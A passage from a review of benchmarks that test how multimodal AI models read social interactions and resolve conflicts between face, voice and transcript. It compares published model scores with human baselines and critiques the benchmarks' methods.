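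When a model correctly answered yes, it also had to supply the reply. Three AI judges gave GPT-4o's replies an average of 76.5 out of 100, but it replied at only 30% of the suitable moments. VITA-1.5 replied at 88% of them and averaged 49.9. When each missed moment counted as zero, VITA-1.5 came first with 44.1, compared with 23.3 for GPT-4o. That lead looks doubtful because human raters scored VITA-1.5 much lower than the AI judges did. Three people rated 29 of its replies without knowing their source and gave them an average of 10.9, while the AI judges gave the same replies 41.7.

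The test stops at a fixed moment and does not measure how long a model takes to answer, although in live conversation a good reply can come too late. *Duplex-MPE* (2026) is a benchmark for a harder setting, group conversations in which a system listens and speaks at the same time.

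## Answering questions about intentions and relationships

A model may know that Maya said "She's bluffing" to Ben without knowing why she told him, how well they know each other or what he will do next. Researchers test whether a model can work these things out by showing it a short video and asking a question, usually multiple-choice. The scores can be misleading because a model may find the answer in the transcript, or even in the wording of the options, without using the images or sound.

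### What the words give away in Social-IQ

An early test of this kind, Social-IQ, appeared in 2019, and Social-IQ 2.0 followed in 2023. The newer version pairs one-minute videos of real interactions with questions such as "Why is the audience laughing?", each with four possible answers. In *Social Caption*, Mathur and colleagues gave the transcripts of 145 of these videos to Qwen2-7B, a text-only language model. It answered 64.6% of the 943 questions correctly. Someone who knew 53% of the answers and guessed the rest would get the same score. People without special training score about 85%.

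The researchers also tested models that could see, with and without the transcript but never with the sound.

| % correct on Social-IQ 2.0 | Frames only | Frames and transcript |
|---|---|---|
| LongVA | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2-VL | 65.3 | 72.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 67.2 | 73.8 |
| GPT-4o | 71.7 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.6 | 78.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2 | 82.1 |

LongVA uses the same language model as the transcript-only test, and adding frames raised its score by only 0.8 points, which could be chance. Qwen2-VL, built on a closely related language model, scored 7.4 points above the transcript-only model, so it did get useful information from the frames. But the frames and the transcript seem to have helped with many of the same questions. If they had helped with unrelated sets of questions, a model that used both perfectly would have scored about 84%, not 72%.

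The transcript helped the two Gemini models very little. Mathur and colleagues take this as a sign that Gemini is better at using visual information. Gemini might also be better at picking the most likely option from the question alone. Testing the models without frames or a transcript could show whether this is the case.

### One question and three channels

*SIV-Bench* (Kong, Zu and colleagues, 2025) describes a clip in which a woman says "do you understand?" in an angry tone to a boy who has been bullying her son. A viewer asked why she says it should answer that she is warning him not to bully her son again. The wrong answers in this table are invented examples of what a viewer might conclude if one channel were missing.

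| Missing channel | What the viewer no longer knows | Wrong answer this invites |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | how angry she sounds | She is checking that he has followed an explanation. |
| Picture | that she is facing a child | She is quarrelling with another adult. |
| Words | what she wants him to accept | She is upset about something he has just broken. |

The same three words could be a warning or a polite check, and her voice is the decisive cue to which one she means. Her face may show the anger too, so someone watching the clip with subtitles but no sound might still get it right. The viewer has to use earlier events to work out whom she is protecting, because neither her voice nor her face shows this.

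Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash chose an answer about discouraging defiance, which fits an angry adult and a child but not the bullying. The model may have recognised the anger but failed to connect it with its cause.

### Removing the questions that models find easy

SIV-Bench contains 2,792 TikTok and YouTube clips that last 32 seconds on average and show 14 kinds of relationship, such as parent and child or colleagues. To find questions that need the video, Kong and colleagues started with about 27,000 questions drafted by AI models. Three models answered each one, and the researchers deleted any that all three got right. At least two people then answered each remaining question, and the researchers kept it only if the people's answers agreed. This left 3,096 questions, and annotators wrote another 2,359, for a total of 5,455.

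The resulting questions are much harder to answer from text alone than those in Social-IQ. Given only the question and its five options, five models scored between 21% and 25%, compared with 20% for random guessing. At least four of the five models answered correctly on 4.2% of the questions. If the models had guessed independently at those accuracies, this would have happened on only about 1% of questions, so the wording probably still gives away a few answers.

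As in *MAVERIX*, removing questions that models find easy exaggerates their gap with people. If a model can answer 80 of 100 draft questions, and the filter deletes 60 that every model got right, its score falls from 80% to 50% (20 out of 40) although its ability is the same. Requiring reviewers to agree also raises people's scores, because it removes questions on which they would have differed.

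| % correct on SIV-Bench | Scene understanding | Inferring states | Prediction | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1 | 54.3 | 60.5 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75.7 | 52.3 | 59.0 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.1 | 52.7 | 59.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.2 | 40.2 | 42.7 | 44.0 |

Scene questions cover what is visible, such as actions, clothes and expressions, while state questions cover emotions, intentions, attitudes and relationships. The larger models had a clear lead on scene questions, but on state questions even the best of them scored only 14 points higher than a model with seven billion parameters.

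Relationships were often the hardest to identify. Models tended to mistake a boss and an employee for colleagues, and a coach and a player for teammates. In both cases, the two relationships share a setting and differ in who gives instructions. Models also relied on stereotypes about places, such as assuming that people in a classroom were a teacher and a student. They mistook two friends wearing different teams' uniforms for teammates, although different uniforms normally indicate opponents.

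The prediction scores are harder to interpret. Some questions are about what will happen next, and others are about what would have happened if something had been different. Most models did better on the second type, for which no video can confirm the answer. In one clip, a mother and son dance together, and the question is what would change if one of them had more experience. The official answer is that the more experienced dancer would lead and adapt. Gemini 2.0 Flash's answer was that the less experienced one would hesitate and struggle, which is less likely given how relaxed they are, but still plausible.

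### Subtitles and sound

Many of the clips already had text on the screen. Kong and colleagues made one version of the clips with all of this text removed and another with English subtitles for the speech. The subtitles are part of the picture, so a model that cannot process audio can still read them. The table shows the average change across the 12 models, in percentage points, compared with the original clips.

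| Change to the picture | Scene understanding | Inferring states | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on-screen text removed | −0.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| Subtitles added | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.7 |

The original text was often a label such as "Buy and Sell" that described the scene, so the loss from removing it doesn't show how much models depend on speech. Adding subtitles is a more direct test, and it helped surprisingly little. In Social-IQ, by contrast, a transcript raised most models' scores by five points or more. The filter may explain part of this difference, because questions that the dialogue answers easily are likely to be among those that all three models got right.

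One comparison tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without the actual soundtrack. Removing it lowered accuracy by 2.4% for states, 2.3% for predictions and 0.35% for scenes. This is the expected pattern, but the drops are small. Either most of these questions can be answered by sight or the model makes little use of the audio. Telling which would require scores from people watching muted clips.

### People on the hardest questions

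People have been tested on only 200 SIV-Bench questions, chosen from those on which models made the most mistakes. Three crowdworkers were right 74.4% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.5% and GPT-5.1 scored 39.0%.

Choosing the questions based on models' mistakes exaggerates the gap between models and people. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.0% on these questions and 61.7% on the full test, and nobody knows how people would score on the full test. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were not among the 12 models in the main comparison, so the selection probably lowered their scores less. A gap of 29 points on 200 questions is also far too large to be due to chance. People clearly found some questions much easier than those two models did, although people also disagreed with the official answer about a quarter of the time.

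GPT-5.1 often refused to draw conclusions from people's appearance where the crowdworkers readily did so. A developer may prefer this caution, since guesses based on looks can be stereotypes, but it lowers the model's score on this test.

### Models that hear the conversation

*HumanSense* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without native audio (the sound itself rather than a transcript). The test has 3,882 questions in 15 tasks. People averaged 87.5% on a sample of 30 questions from each task. The best model, Qwen2.5-Omni, averaged 57.8% over the 13 video tasks.

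| % correct, 30 questions per task | People | Qwen2.5-Omni, with sound | GPT-4o, pictures only | InternVL3-8B, pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the two getting on well? | 96.7 | 76.7 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| What is their relationship? | 83.3 | 60.0 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| Is the speaker lying? | 53.3 | 56.7 | 30.0 | 66.7 |
| Which expression should a listener show? | 86.7 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 63.3 |

The relationship questions have factual answers, because the videos come from a YouTube channel whose guests state how they know each other. The questions about familiarity, on which people scored 90%, use videos from the same channel. The answers about whether two people were getting on well are less certain, because a language model scored features such as the atmosphere and harmony of each conversation, and people then inspected the results.

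People did barely better than chance on questions about lying, much as in older research on lie detection. InternVL3's apparent lead is probably luck, since it scored only 55.5% on the full set of these questions.

On the full sets, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 71.3% on questions about getting on well and 65.0% on questions about relationships. Qwen2.5-VL, a related model of similar size that cannot process sound, scored 62.7% and 48.5%. Turning off Qwen2.5-Omni's sound also lowered its scores on both tasks, which is better evidence that sound helped. But Qin and colleagues did not test the model with pictures and a transcript but no sound, so the gain could come entirely from the spoken words. Processing sound also does not guarantee higher scores, since IXC2.5-OmniLive, which can process it, scored 56.0% and 47.0%, no better than several models that cannot.

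All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and all except GPT-4o have at most ten billion parameters. The results of a more recent comparison are very different.

### Current models and the timing of a response

*PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for 17 models on 1,000 questions about 630 recorded interactions. The questions cover eight abilities, from identifying who did what to judging what a person needs and when to offer it. Five people each answered a random sample of 300 questions. The Gemini models received the video with its sound, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol received frames and a transcript.

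| % correct | People | Gemini 3.6 Flash, sound | Gemini 3.1 Pro, sound | Claude Opus 5, transcript | GPT-5.6 Sol, transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who did what to whom | 91.9 | 93.8 | 93.6 | 91.9 | 93.8 |
| Psychological states | 82.8 | 82.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 80.6 |
| Needs | 80.7 | 76.3 | 67.5 | 76.8 | 72.2 |
| When to respond | 79.4 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 54.2 | 48.6 |
| What to say | 87.0 | 83.0 | 71.7 | 82.5 | 78.9 |
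| What to do | 85.1 | 93.6 | 83.5 | 89.4 | 87.2 |
| Using earlier history | 82.5 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 95.1 | 98.4 |
| Risk and consent | 89.2 | 93.2 | 90.4 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Average of the eight | 84.8 | 85.7 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 81.1 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash matched the average person overall, partly because its higher scores on some tasks offset lower scores on others. All four models scored more than 12 points above people at using information from earlier meetings, which mainly requires reading and remembering, but at least 12 points below people at judging when to respond.

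The two Gemini models tied for first place on timing questions. The other six commercial models worked from transcripts and scored between 49% and 54%, even though several equalled or beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on average. Sound may explain the Gemini models' advantage, since pauses and unfinished sentences are easier to hear than to read. This evidence is only suggestive, because both leaders belong to the same family and the test has only 72 timing questions. After further training on similar questions, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, improved its average from 47.7% to 72.6%, but its timing score fell from 40.3% to 31.9%.

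Pooling the models' answers didn't help with timing either. The most popular answer among the eight commercial models was right 57.6% of the time, less often than the best single model. On 21 of the 72 questions, at least five of the eight models chose the same wrong answer, so the majority vote was wrong too.

The match with people is also weak evidence of social perception, because many PsycheMME questions can be answered without the video. Hu and colleagues tested this by withholding inputs from two small models.

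| Average % correct | Question only | Transcript only | Frames only | Frames and transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.0 | 67.0 | 73.4 | 76.5 |
| MiniCPM-V4.5 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 65.7 | 69.7 |

Qwen3.5-9B kept more than four-fifths of its score without the video or sound. General knowledge about considerate behaviour often suggests the right option, such as respecting a refusal. The larger models may do even better from the question alone, but the researchers did not test them this way. Unlike Kong and colleagues, they had not removed questions that models answered easily.

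### Whether the stated reasons match people's

For *Social Genome*, Mathur, Qian and colleagues (2025) asked people to explain the evidence behind 1,486 answers about 272 Social-IQ 2.0 videos. The annotators wrote 5,777 steps and marked the source of each one. They cited something visible in 44% of steps, something said in 27% and the sound of a voice in 17%. About half of the steps also drew on outside knowledge, such as what a raised hand means when someone wants a "high five". Almost half of the explanations cited the sound of a voice at least once, so people believe they use tone even when the words are available.

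People answered 85.3% of these questions correctly, compared with 74.4% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 71.0% for GPT-4o. To compare explanations, the researchers turned each step into a vector and measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. If a model gives *n* steps *e*_i and a person gives steps *h*_j, the step score is

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ_i max_j cos(*e*_i, *h*_j).

Suppose a model gives two reasons for the woman's question to the boy. If "she sounds furious" has a similarity of 0.8 to the closest human step and "they are outdoors" has 0.4, the score is the mean of the two, 0.6. No model reached 0.5 on average. The models also differed from people in the type and order of evidence they used. On a scale where 1 means the same sequence of visual, verbal, vocal and outside evidence, the best result was 0.53.

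These scores show that models and people explain their answers differently, but they are a poor measure of how good the models' reasons are. The formula averages over the model's own steps, so leaving out an important step from the human explanation doesn't lower its score. Video-ChatGPT often had the highest step score despite being one of the two least accurate models. A model would also have to repeat one annotator's explanation to get a perfect score, though another person who answered correctly might well cite different cues.

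Examples of human explanations made some models' sequences of evidence more like people's but did not generally improve their answers. Accuracy fell as the number of examples grew for every model except GPT-4o, which improved slightly with 16. Imitating the form of the explanations evidently did not help the models perceive the cues behind them.

In SIV-Bench, models' explanations were usually closer to people's when the models answered correctly. For GPT-5.1, the similarity was 0.57 for correct answers and 0.51 for wrong ones. Kong and colleagues regard this as proof that good answers require humanlike inference. A simpler explanation is that explanations for the same answer will mention some of the same things.

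Hu and colleagues took another approach and reduced the credit for correct answers with poor reasons. The score for one question is

*v* = *a* · *c* · *e* · *l* / 1.44,

where *a* is the credit for the answer, *c* is 1 if the model gives an informative reason and 0 if not, and *e* and *l* rate the evidence and the logic, each up to 1.2. A correct answer with adequate but not strong reasons gets 1/1.44, or 69% of the credit.

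Across all 17 models, 49.7% of correct answers about timing rested on weak or contradicted evidence, compared with 7.6% of correct answers to other questions with a single right option. Some of the correct timing answers were therefore probably lucky or came from general rules about politeness. In one example on another topic, a Gemini model chose the right way to respond but justified it with cues from the wrong part of the video.

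Qwen3.8-27B, one of the competing models, produced the ratings from written notes about the cues, not from the video. Psychologists endorsed 90% of a sample of its decisions, but they saw each decision before judging it, which makes agreement more likely. A good rating also doesn't prove that a model used the evidence it cited, because the model could generate an answer first and a reason afterwards.

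### Descriptions without answer options

Answer options help by giving a model clues about what to look for, so for *Social Caption*, Mathur and colleagues had ten models describe 50 of the Social-IQ videos in their own words, once in general and once with a particular question in mind. Two people rated each description from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including how well it covered the individuals, their relationships and their emotions, for a total between 6 and 30. As in the multiple-choice test, the models saw frames from the videos but had no sound.

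| Model | Multiple choice with transcript, % correct | General description | Description for a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1 | 26.1 | 25.9 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 22.9 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 70.0 | 23.2 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 68.4 | 14.8 | 8.9 |

Qwen2.5-VL trailed GPT-4o by almost nine points on multiple choice, but raters found its general descriptions about equally good. Qwen2.5-Omni did nearly as well as Qwen2.5-VL when choosing from four answers, but the descriptions it wrote for a question scored close to the minimum. Two of the six ratings were for detail and for following instructions, so short or badly organised answers explain some of the difference. They can't explain all of it, because full marks on the other four ratings would have brought the total to at least 22 points.

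AI judges gave higher scores than people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own general descriptions an average of 29.96 out of 30, nearly four points more than the human raters did. The gap was even larger for GPT-4o's descriptions, at almost five points. The judges gave low scores to descriptions paired with the wrong video, but recognizing that a description is unrelated to the scene is much easier than noticing that it misreads why someone acted.

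## What models do when face, voice and words disagree

Cue conflicts are the best test of whether a model integrates face and voice, because when the two agree, a model can reach the same answer from either one alone. If the face is miserable and the voice cheerful, a model that relies on one channel will give that channel's answer. The test needs some clips in which the voice matches the speaker's mood and others in which only the face does. A program that always followed the voice would get only the first kind right.

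People send mixed signals because of social norms, deliberate control of emotion and feelings that show unintentionally, according to *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). In one of the paper's clips, a man whose wife has amnesia and no longer recognises him speaks in a calm, neutral tone while his face shows sorrow. Together, his face and voice suggest to a viewer that he is sad and hiding it, which neither would show alone.

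Sarcasm also depends on the mismatch, because a listener who hears praise in a contemptuous voice concludes that the speaker means the opposite. Zhou, Patel and colleagues (2025) note in *AV-EMO-Reasoning* that a sarcastic speaker's voice can be flat, which leaves the face as the main clue. They cite evidence that people readily notice a smile with a cold tone and adjust what they expect of the speaker.

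Most tests give no credit for this fuller reading. The model gives one emotion and the test checks which channel it matches, so a model that answers "sad" for the husband gets full marks even if it didn't use his voice or detect that he was hiding anything.

### When only the face shows the emotion

Han and colleagues collected 1,500 film and television clips. In 500 of them only the picture matched the true emotion, in 500 only the sound did, and in 500 both did. To sort the clips, GPT-4o labelled the picture and the sound separately, and Emotion-LLaMA, a model trained to recognise and explain emotions, labelled the whole clip. Three people checked the labels. The correct answer was the emotion given in at least two of the three labels.

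| Accuracy, % | Only the picture shows the emotion | Only the sound shows it | Both show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN (no picture) | 29.4 | 53.4 | 47.7 |
| Chat-UniVi (no sound) | 43.4 | 42.3 | 50.4 |
| VITA-1.5 | 49.4 | 57.5 | 57.2 |
| Emotion-LLaMA | 47.7 | 59.9 | 59.2 |
| MoSEAR (the proposed repair) | 58.4 | 65.3 | 67.7 |

Emotion-LLaMA was 12 points less accurate on clips in which the picture was right than on clips in which the sound was right. Han and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on sound, but Chat-UniVi's scores suggest that the expressions in the clips in which the picture was right may be hard for models to read. Chat-UniVi received no sound, so it should have done much better on those clips than on the others, yet it scored only one point higher. Emotion-LLaMA's recall, the share of correct emotions that its answers included, was also almost the same for both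 kinds of conflict (51.5% and 51.6%).

The preference may come from the number of vectors that represent each channel. Emotion-LLaMA receives 256 vectors for the picture and one for the sound. When it names the emotion, the sound vector gets more than 0.15 of the attention in the middle layers, while no single picture vector gets more than about 0.001. Han and colleagues trained versions of the model with more and more copies of the sound vector. Accuracy rose on the clips where the picture was right and fell on those where the sound was right, until, at 256 copies, the model favoured the picture. The copies added no information, so the number of vectors itself affects which channel the model follows. The model favours the channel with fewer vectors, perhaps because that channel's evidence is concentrated in one place.

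The repair, MoSEAR, has two parts. The first adds small trainable modules that process picture vectors separately from the others. A gate gives the picture module the weight

λ = ½ + ε · tanh(*f*),

where *f* is a number calculated from the clip and tanh always lies between −1 and 1. With ε set to 0.1, the weight stays between 0.4 and 0.6, so neither side can take over.

The second part works while the model is answering. Each layer contains several attention heads, which are units that distribute attention in parallel. Suppose a head gives the sound a total attention of *S*_A and the picture *S*_V, while the ratio of sound to picture attention in the whole layer is *c*. If the layer favours sound and the head favours it even more, MoSEAR moves

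Δ = (*S*_A − *c* · *S*_V) / (1 + *c*)

from the sound to the picture. With *S*_A = 0.6, *S*_V = 0.2 and *c* = 1.5, it moves 0.12. The head then gives 0.48 to the sound and 0.32 to the picture, which matches the layer's ratio of 1.5.

MoSEAR improved accuracy on all three kinds of clip and cut the gap between the two kinds of conflict from 12 points to 7. Moving attention helped even without the new modules, raising Emotion-LLaMA's average of accuracy and recall by 2.7 points on clips where the picture was right and slightly on clips where the sound was right. An older method, which boosts attention to every picture vector, gained 2.5 points where the picture was right but lost 1.8 where the sound was right.

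Human ratings of the models' explanations are less encouraging about the bias. Three people scored the explanations out of ten without knowing which model had written each one. MoSEAR's average was 0.35 higher than Emotion-LLaMA's where the picture was right and 0.77 higher where the sound was right. By this measure, MoSEAR's explanations were better in both cases, but the gap between the two cases was wider than Emotion-LLaMA's.

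### Following the voice against the face

Zhou and colleagues created conflicts by taking two recordings of the same speaker expressing opposite emotions and joining the voice from one to the face from the other. They also made synthetic versions with generated speech and animated faces. The table shows the results for the real recordings.

| % of answers | Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
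|---|---|---|---|
| Correct from the voice, with a frozen picture | 58 | 72 | 55 |
| Correct from the face, with noise for sound | 77 | 76 | 79 |
| In a conflict, matched the voice | 67 | 76 | 64 |
| In a conflict, matched the face | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| In a conflict, matched neither | 30 | 22 | 25 |

All three models did better with the face than with the voice, yet they overwhelmingly followed the voice when the two disagreed. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a preference for the weaker channel, the opposite of weighting each channel by its precision.

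The models clearly relied more on the voice than on the face, but it is less certain that the voice was the weaker channel. With both channels present, the models were right 72% to 77% of the time, but their average F1 score over the four emotions was only 0.29 to 0.36. A program that always named an emotion found in 77% of the clips would be 77% accurate with an average F1 of 0.22. The models were therefore poor at recognising the less common emotions, and their high scores from the face alone may partly come from giving the most common answer when there was no voice.

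*EmoMM* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on conflicts that occurred naturally in 4,000 Chinese and English clips. Annotators judged the transcript, sound and picture separately for the English half, and the Chinese half already had such labels. Models followed the transcript most readily, then the sound, then the picture. To measure each channel's contribution, the researchers averaged the gain in accuracy from adding it to every combination of the others. The picture supplied 33.3% of the total contribution when the channels agreed and 20.8% when at least one conflicted with the overall emotion.

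Some preference for the transcript was reasonable, because it matched the overall emotion more closely than the other channels did. But the models also missed useful evidence in the picture. When Sun and colleagues hid everything except the person, adding the picture raised accuracy instead of lowering it. The background had apparently made it harder for the models to use evidence from the face and body.

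### Replacing the sound and picture

A natural conflict shows which channel a model follows, but not whether that channel normally helps. *When Audio and Video Mislead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured both by giving models the correct sound and picture for a line of dialogue, leaving them out, or replacing them with material from another conversation. The models always received the correct transcript and up to ten earlier lines. The test used 2,610 lines from the sitcom collection MELD and 7,380 from the acted dialogues of IEMOCAP. The table gives the percentage of emotions each model named correctly. Where only one channel is unrelated, the other is correct.

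| Model and collection | Text only | Text, sound | Text, picture | Text, sound, picture | Unrelated sound | Unrelated picture | Both unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, MELD | 61.88 | 63.22 | 61.00 | 62.84 | 59.00 | 62.34 | 58.16 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5, MELD | 36.63 | 40.73 | 36.90 | 36.63 | 34.71 | 33.14 | 32.95 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6, MELD | 43.10 | 43.41 | 41.88 | 44.48 | 43.30 | 44.56 | 41.61 |
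| Qwen2.5-Omni, IEMOCAP | 49.82 | 51.41 | 48.21 | 50.42 | 46.59 | 49.66 | 45.42 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5, IEMOCAP | 46.34 | 50.46 | 45.53 | 49.20 | 45.11 | 47.21 | 43.02 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6, IEMOCAP | 45.07 | 48.63 | 46.02 | 47.76 | 46.78 | 47.43 | 46.04 |

The correct sound raised accuracy in all six rows, reliably in four of them. Adding the picture to the text helped in only two rows, and adding it to the text and sound lowered accuracy in five. The clearest case is Baichuan on MELD, where the sound raised the score from 36.63% to 40.73% and the picture lowered it back to 36.63%.

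Kim and colleagues repeated the replacements with three different pairings of lines and unrelated clips, which gave 18 comparisons across the models and collections. In all 18, accuracy was reliably lower with unrelated sound and picture than with the correct ones.

### A channel that helps and a channel that sways

A fall in accuracy after a replacement has two possible causes. The model has lost useful evidence, and it may also have been misled by the new material. To separate them, Kim and colleagues compared each replacement with simply leaving the channel out. They distinguish three quantities:

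- utility = accuracy with the correct channel − accuracy without it;
- sensitivity = the share of answers that change when an unrelated channel replaces the correct one;
- interference beyond omission = accuracy with the unrelated channel − accuracy without it, where a negative number means harm.

On MELD, sound and picture had considerable influence on Qwen2.5-Omni's answers but gave it little net benefit. Adding the correct sound and picture to the text raised accuracy by only about one point, which could be chance. Replacing both with unrelated sound and picture changed 18.8% of its answers, and replacing only the sound changed 15.1%. Accuracy fell by much less, because some answers changed from one wrong answer to another, which doesn't affect the score, and others changed from wrong to right, which raises it. With unrelated sound and picture, the model's accuracy was reliably 3.7 points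 lower than with text alone.

Across all pairings, models did reliably worse with unrelated material than with that material left out in 32 of 54 comparisons, and reliably better in seven. On IEMOCAP, MiniCPM scored about 1.6 points higher with unrelated sound and picture than with text alone, although most of the evidence for this gain disappeared when failures to answer counted as errors. A model can therefore be less accurate with an unrelated clip than with the correct one without being misled by the unrelated clip.

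The replacements did not always create an emotional conflict, since some unrelated clips expressed the same emotion as the original. With unrelated sound on MELD, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy was 7.6 points lower when the emotions differed than when they matched, after adjustment for the mix of emotions. This suggests that the new clip's emotion mattered, but the pattern was reliable on both of the study's measures in only three of 18 settings. The unrelated speech also contained words that contradicted the transcript, so the experiment tests reliance on the whole soundtrack, not just tone.

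To find where the misleading sound affected the answer, the researchers took 106 MELD lines that Qwen2.5-Omni got right with the correct clip and wrong with unrelated sound. At the moment when the model chose the emotion word, they blocked its attention to the sound in one group of layers at a time. As a control, they blocked the same number of connections to the picture. They measured

*m* = log *p*(correct emotion) − log *p*(most likely wrong emotion),

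which is negative when the model prefers a wrong emotion. Compared with the control, blocking the sound made almost no difference in the first nine layers, helped somewhat in the middle ones and helped most in the last nine. There it raised *m* by 0.17, which makes the correct emotion about 19% more likely relative to its closest rival.

That corrected only 9.43% of the answers, or ten lines. The block applied to a single step, so it didn't remove information the model had already carried from the sound to other positions. The last layers therefore still draw on misleading sound when choosing the answer, but the result doesn't show where the error begins.

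### Committing to one account

Conflicts also mislead models about plain facts. *C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026) contains about 3,400 questions that require a model to combine information from several channels or resolve a contradiction between them. In one video, a person rides a board down a sandy slope and flips forward when the board's nose digs into the sand. A voice says that the front of the board snapped off. When asked what caused the flip, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the voice's explanation, although the board was visibly intact.

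Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score of any model tested, 73.17%, compared with 88.64% for people. The human figure is rough because it comes from 250 questions, each answered by one person. Gemini may have had an advantage because an earlier Gemini model helped write the questions.

Across ten open models, 86% to 95% of failures came from relying on one channel and ignoring the others. The other 5% to 14% came from combining several channels incompletely. The models did much better when something indicated which channel to trust. They averaged 61.6% on questions with a disclaimer, for example that a ruler in the picture was only illustrative. They averaged 5.5% on questions like the one about the board, where a confident voice gives a false cause and only the video contradicts it.

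The channel that misled the models also changed with the question. When the sound suggested the wrong setting for a scene, the models mistakenly followed the sound far more often than text or prior expectations (52% against 17%). When the clip suggested a false cause, they mistakenly followed text or prior expectations more often than sound (67% against 18%), although the false cause was spoken aloud. Mukherjee and colleagues classify most of these errors as text dominance because the models accepted the verbal account without checking the video, but other researchers might reasonably classify them as sound dominance.

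### Why sound wins in some tests and pictures in others

Outside emotion recognition, models usually follow the picture when it conflicts with sound or text. Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, gave ten models a picture, a sound and a sentence about three different things, and asked which option best described the example. Eight models chose the option matching the picture more than half of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 72% of cases and the option matching the sentence in 7%. No model chose the option matching the sound in more than about a fifth of cases. When given only two of the three inputs, models followed the picture over sound or text, and text over sound. Cho and colleagues also found that some models followed text over sound when there was no picture.

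| Test | Picture | Sound | Channel that models favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | an object or event | the sound of another one | picture |
| Han and colleagues | a person speaking | the person's speech | sound |
| Zhou and colleagues | a person speaking | speech with the opposite emotion | sound |
| Sun and colleagues | a person speaking | the person's speech | transcript, then sound |

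The choice of models cannot explain the difference, because both tests included Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o 2.6. Both models favoured the picture in Yan and colleagues' test, but on Zhou and colleagues' conflicting examples they matched the voice at least 60% of the time and the face at most 14%.

A more promising explanation is that speech also carries words. A model whose audio encoder was trained mainly for transcription may respond much more strongly to a spoken sentence than to a bark. *Tri-PvP* (Piao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by presenting the same conflicts in different forms. The sound was either a recording, such as a cat meowing, or a voice saying that a cat was involved. The picture was either a photograph or a written statement on a white background. The third channel was a typed statement that always named something else. The next table shows how often two models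 gave the answer that matched the sound, averaged over all six possible orders of the three channels.

| % of answers matching the sound | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, recorded sound | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| Photograph, spoken claim | 14.5 | 7.8 |
| Written statement, recorded sound | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Written statement, spoken claim | 12.0 | 8.2 |

Sound had more influence when it contained words. With the picture first and the sound second, the effect on Gemma was even larger, a rise from 0.9% to 25.4%. Words had the opposite effect in pictures, where most models followed a photograph more often than a written statement. Piao and colleagues suggest that each encoder best passes on what its training emphasised, which is visible content for pictures and words for sound.

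But the words alone can't explain why models follow the voice more than the face. When a photograph contradicted a spoken claim, Gemma followed the photograph 57% of the time and Qwen2.5-Omni 50%, several times as often as they followed the voice. In Zhou and colleagues' synthetic clips, each pair used the same script for both emotions, and the models still followed the voice far more than the face. In Kim and colleagues' study, the correct sound improved the models' answers even though they already had the transcript, so it must have added something they weren't getting from the written words, such as tone or emphasis.

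The other part of the explanation is probably how easy the picture is to read. A dog in a photograph is easy to recognise, while a strained expression may be slight, brief and surrounded by irrelevant background. This is supported by Sun and colleagues' test, where hiding the background helped, and by Chat-UniVi's poor results on clips where only the picture was right. A quarter of Piao and colleagues' conflicts concern emotion, using posed photographs of faces and CREMA-D voices, but their main results pool these with animals, places and musical instruments. A direct test would pair neutral sentences with faces and voices that are equally easy to recognise in isolation, both for people and for the models.

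Such a test would also need to vary the order of the inputs. When the claim in every channel was expressed in words, Gemma gave the picture's answer 76% of the time if the picture came first and 17% if it came in the middle. Qwen2.5-Omni gave the picture's answer 12% of the time if the picture came first and 44% if it came last. These changes are larger than many of the differences that researchers attribute to a preference for one channel.

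### Noticing the disagreement

If nothing indicates which channel is right, a sensible viewer might say so. Piao and colleagues counted answers that acknowledged the conflict, listed all three claims without choosing, or declined to answer. Models gave such answers most often when every claim was in words. Qwen2.5-Omni did so in 60.1% of those cases, and the other four models did so in 1.5% to 13.6%.

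*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) measures whether models abstain at the right times. The researchers started with video, sound and text about the same thing, such as a dog barking, and replaced one, two or all three channels with content about other things. Each of the 255 questions had four possible answers and an option to abstain. Eight combinations of replacements and two sets of media, one real and one synthetic, brought the total to 4,080 cases.

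| % of cases in which the answer was to abstain (synthetic media) | Two channels replaced | All three replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 1.2 | 97.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43.8 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 20.0 | 59.6 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 5.0 | 14.9 |

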